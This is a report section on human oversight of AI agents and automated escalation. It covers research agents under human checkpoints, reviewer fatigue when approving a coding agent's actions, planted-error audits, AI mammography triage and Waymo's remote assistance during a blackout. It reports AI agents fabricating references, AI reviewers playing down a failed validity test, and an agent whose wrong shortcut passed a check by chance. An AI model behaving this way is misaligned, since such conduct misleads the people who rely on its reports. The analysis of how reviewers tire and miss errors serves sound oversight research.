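The strongest contrary evidence comes from a June 2026 experiment in social science. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out complete studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper, using four collections of data about health and population. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the unrestricted version, they worked from start to finish without a person. The restricted version differed in two ways:

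- Fixed code, instead of code that the model wrote for the occasion, prepared the data and calculated the results.
- A person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the finished paper.

Three experts who didn't know which version they were judging found critical failures in 72 of 100 unrestricted runs and 16 of 100 restricted ones. Invented references and other fabrications were the main failure in 21 of the unrestricted runs and 3 of the restricted ones. Critical failures fell most, from 88% to 16% of runs, on Chinese population registers from the 18th to early 20th centuries, which the model had probably seen least about in training. This is an encouraging sign that the restrictions help with knowledge gaps.

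The 72% and 16% don't show what the people contributed, because the fixed code changed at the same time. Zhu and colleagues separated the two effects in 80 further runs, 20 for each combination. The table shows the share of runs with a critical failure.

| | With human checkpoints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Human checkpoints reduced failures by 15 or 25 percentage points. With 20 runs in each group, that is a difference of only three or five runs, so the true benefit could be considerably smaller or larger.

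A run also counted as a success if a person refused to approve a flawed study. Among the 200 main runs, 35% of the restricted ones lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures. The difference is probably mostly studies that somebody stopped. Stopping bad studies is valuable, but it means the reviewers succeeded partly by discarding work.

One example suggests why these reviewers did better than the programmers. The agents wanted to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation in the body, by comparing rural and urban people. This comparison requires the two groups to have followed similar trends before the scheme began, and a test in the fixed code showed that they hadn't. The AI reviewers at first played the problem down, but the person at the last checkpoint saw the test result and refused to approve the paper.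 Like the programmers who saw a failed check, this reviewer had a visible sign that something was wrong.

### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's detection rate may also depend on how much a system escalates. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a person who approves or blocks the actions of a coding agent. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity C, and then gets worse with each further review:

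chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, of which 83 counted as dangerous. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated those above a threshold. A dangerous action gets through if its score is too low for escalation or if the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold makes the first failure less common but the second more common.

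| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With capacity 25, escalating every action lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones, all because of reviewer fatigue. Escalating 64% of actions lets through about 35, even though the system approves some dangerous actions without asking anyone.

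The reviewer was simulated, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed decline. It shows that more review can make a system less safe if people tire in this way, but not how much review is too much for real people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a person can take a break.

The percentages are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions and the risk scores separated them poorly. Turan alone decided which 83 actions counted as dangerous, and 52 of them needed only approval, not blocking. When a language model labelled the same actions in three roles, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. A detection rate means little if reviewers disagree this much about what counts as an error.

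Real reviewers probably differ from the simulated one both early and late in a session. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most silent defects while still fresh, and did better in the second half of a short session. A firm would need to measure how many cases its own reviewers can handle.

### Fewer and clearer requests

The simplest remedy for fatigue is to ask people less often. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode of Claude Code in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan before the agent starts, instead of approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends having people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

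Approving an agent's plan saves attention, but people can then miss errors that arise during the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

Showing reviewers how confident a system is may not direct their attention well. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* describes radiologists who often overrode an AI tool's predictions when it was confident, and often gave up their own better judgement in favour of its predictions when it was uncertain. The tool gave them little indication of when to trust it. Training people to use confidence figures might help, but a high figure would still discourage them from checking for errors that the system makes confidently.

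### Measuring detection with planted errors

A firm can measure reviewers' detection rate only on cases where it already knows the answer, because nobody knows how many real errors they miss. The Python tasks tested reviewers this way with hidden defects. Airport screeners are tested during their daily work with fake weapon images, and are told at once whether they spotted each one.

Testing this way takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 15 of 25, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 77%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. A team that reads about 50 transcripts a week, as Pistillo and colleagues say Anthropic does, would take 20 weeks to reach 100 planted errors if it added five each week.

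A single average would also mislead, because the programmers fixed 75% of one kind of defect and 8% of another. A firm that planted only obvious errors would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Planting errors also makes them more common in the queue, which may keep reviewers more alert. That is good for safety, but the measured rate then holds only while the tests continue. The firm must also make sure that planted errors don't take effect if a reviewer approves them.

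### What reviewers need to know

Even an alert reviewer can miss an error if the result looks right. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a biology laboratory they observed testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance that fly was close to the average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. Researchers found the mistake only when they read the record of the agent's steps.

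Reading such records takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east.

A well-chosen check can replace much of that reading. In another task, the agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which move alternately when a fly walks. If the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds, but only somebody who knows how flies walk would think of it. It can also miss errors. If the agent confuses a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one, every label can shift by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

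Passi and Singh conclude that people can step in effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have enough control to redirect it. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory whose members study agents' errors professionally, and most reviewers would have less time and less practice.

Using AI can also deprive people of practice. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that people lose skills they hand over to automated systems, including the skills needed to supervise those systems. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their expertise. The World Economic Forum article compares this with aviation, where pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot.

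Expertise still can't make up for a missing fact. To prevent the overload on the power line, even an expert supervisor would need a reason to call the engineer and the authority to delay the action until someone answered.

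## What has happened where escalation is in daily use?

In two fields, automated systems decide every day how much human attention a case gets. Some breast-cancer screening programmes use AI to choose whether one radiologist or two will read a scan, and driverless taxis send requests for advice to remote workers when a situation is unclear. The screening results are good, although a radiologist still read every scan. The taxis usually get an answer promptly, but one evening in December 2025 they sent so many requests at once that some stood waiting at intersections.

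### One radiologist or two

In many screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). Each reads hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need a second reader.

An AI program called Transpara gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. A person still read every scan, and only the number of readers per scan fell.

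The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The table combines the published results.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
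| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. If double reading counts as 2 readings, that leaves an average of 1.12 readings per scan, so roughly one scan in eight had a second reader.

*Interval cancers* are the ones screening missed. The trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), defines them as cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, that screening had not detected. They also explain the sensitivity figures:

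sensitivity = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers) = 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

On the main question, dropping the second reader for most scans did not lead to more missed cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers in that group.

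The higher detection rate is harder to interpret, because AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within about two years. Some may be tumours caught early, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The extra detection did not come from recalling many more healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

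The trial used AI both to remove a reader and to help the remaining one, so it can't show how a single radiologist would do with the score but without the other help. If a low score made radiologists look less carefully, as research on automation bias would predict, the count of interval cancers already includes any cancers they missed.

### Cancers with a low score

The study of different versions of the program, which used Norwegian screening data, shows the limits of such a score. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version that MASAI used. But it gave the top score to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed, compared with 45.0% before. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader with either version.

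A second reader could not have found all of the others either. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports on radiologists who re-examined the earlier scans of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in the scans of only 37 women (31.1%). For the other 82, the information a reader needed was not visible in the image.

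In those cases a different test may help more than another reader. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which an AI tool scored mammograms. The researchers invited women whose mammograms had been read as negative but whose scores were in the top 6.9%. Half of the participants, chosen at random, then had an MRI, which can show cancers that mammograms miss. This is similar to an agent looking something up when it is unsure.

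### Programs that clear or refer scans

Screening could save more work if nobody read the scans that the software rated normal. PRAIM, a German study of about 463,000 women, came closer to this than MASAI did. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the software labelled some scans as clearly normal, but radiologists still read them. As a safety net, if a radiologist judged a scan normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

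Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second radiologist might have found some of these anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the scans labelled normal, all of which screening would have missed if the software had cleared those scans by itself. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study was not randomised and the two groups of women may have differed.

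AI programs can also refer cases without a person's approval. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan whose risk score exceeded a preset limit went to the conference where radiologists settle doubtful cases, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could add cases to the conference but not remove them, so its mistakes took up reading time but did not cause missed cancers.

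### How a driverless taxi asks for help

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies on staff it calls Remote Assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer specific questions that a car sends, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. They do not watch the cars. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

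This is pure escalation, since the staff see only the situations that the software flags as ambiguous. If the software confidently misjudges a situation, it doesn't alert them. Nobody outside the companies knows how often cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says he asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, and all seven refused to answer.

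Escalation also fails when the person gives a wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one such case. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hit. The car had already stopped before it sent the question, so the worker's answer made the outcome worse. The software can reject bad advice but did not, perhaps because the uncertainty that prompted the question also kept it from detecting the error.

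### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car first asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply.

Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some traffic lights were out as early as noon, and for several hours the cars crossed those intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

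The surge did not mean that the cars were bad at dark signals. They crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The trouble came from a rule that made sense for one car at a time. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help about once an hour, for unrelated reasons, and each answer takes half a minute. The total then stays close to 3,000 requests an hour, with chance variation of only about 55, and keeps 25 of the 70 staff busy. Now suppose 800 cars enter a blackout and each wants confirmation after every two minutes of driving. About 52 staff are free to help them, and together they can give 104 answers a minute. Each car then gets an answer only once every 7.7 minutes:

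800 cars ÷ 104 answers a minute ≈ 7.7 minutes

Driving takes two of those minutes and the answer takes half a minute, so the car spends about five minutes waiting. The request rates are invented, but they show how a team with plenty of spare capacity on an ordinary day can fall far behind when all the requests have the same cause. Markey's report raises concerns about signal delays of a fraction of a second between cars and remote staff, but the delay that mattered in this example was the time in the queue.

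Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, the regulator's definition of a stoppage. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, up to 64 in all, staff or others had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were due to the queue.

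The city's account is harsher. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

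SFCTA, the county transportation authority, noted after a city hearing that the surge in questions from the cars had also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency services. Emergency dispatchers therefore could not easily report cars that were in the way. They made 31 calls, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

Waymo and the city each have an interest in their own version. Waymo says it knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand that day, while the city documented at least four. The city's records are probably incomplete too, since its staff were busy with the emergency and were not trying to measure the effect of driverless cars.

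### What changed afterwards

Waymo made two technical changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason the lights are off, so they send fewer requests. Waymo said it had set its confirmation rules during early deployment and was adjusting them to its current scale.

This change is sensible because hundreds of cars were sending nearly the same question, and knowing that the district had no power answered much of it. But the change reduces the number of questions without adding people to answer them, and it removes a human check in unusual conditions. It also covers only power cuts. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who wants regulators to demand proof that the companies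 can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote staff. At the city hearing, according to the local news site The Voice of San Francisco, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said that Waymo needed a workforce it could expand in an emergency.

In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again, this time because cars had got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, a problem that marking a district as blacked out does not address. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the cars caused traffic jams.

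California also approved tighter rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and when officials declare an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The state can limit the size of a company's fleet, and companies must report more data on cars that get stuck. The legal text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires a company to describe what triggers a request for remote help and how long responses take. These rules deal mainly with getting stopped cars out of the way. Companies still mostly decide how unsure a car must be before it asks for help.

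### Screening and taxis compared

| | Breast screening in MASAI | Waymo's taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The researchers, in the trial's rules | The company, which can change it with a software update |
| Who makes the final decision? | Radiologists | The car |
| Does a person see cases that the system does not flag? | Yes, one radiologist | No |
| What happens while a case waits? | The woman waits for her result | The car may stand in the road |
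| Is there a safe default? | Yes, two radiologists read the scan | Only partly, because a stopped car can block others |
| How do missed cases come to light? | As cancers in the following two years | Through crashes, cameras and complaints |

Differences in how long a case can wait and in the safe default explain much of why one system coped with its queue and the other did not. Screening appointments are booked in advance, so a programme knows roughly how many scans will arrive. If a new X-ray machine made the software give many more scans a score of 10, the radiologists would face a surge too, but their list would just get longer, and a delay of a day or two would rarely matter. If the software failed completely, the programme could go back to having two radiologists read each scan.

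California's rules call a driverless taxi's stop a "minimal risk condition" if it is stable and lowers the risk of a crash. Stopping may be right for the passenger but bad for an ambulance behind the car, and the harm grows with the number of cars that stop at once. According to Markey's report, companies often design their cars to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. That works only if there is room to pull over and the car can get there without advice.

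Misses are also easier to discover in screening, because a tumour that nobody saw usually becomes apparent later. The MASAI researchers could compare misses directly between two randomly chosen groups. This took nearly five years, from the first women joining in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026, and by then researchers were already testing a newer version of the software.

A robotaxi's mistake can be obvious within seconds if there is a crash, but a dangerous crossing that ends well may leave no trace outside the company. Investigators could reconstruct the Austin incident from video evidence, and the school bus carried cameras that film passing drivers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, citing trade secrets, at first refused to say how many of its cars had stalled in the power cut. Waymo released the total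 three weeks later. In February 2026 San Francisco still had no access to the location and duration of each stop, which it wanted for planning its response to the next emergency.
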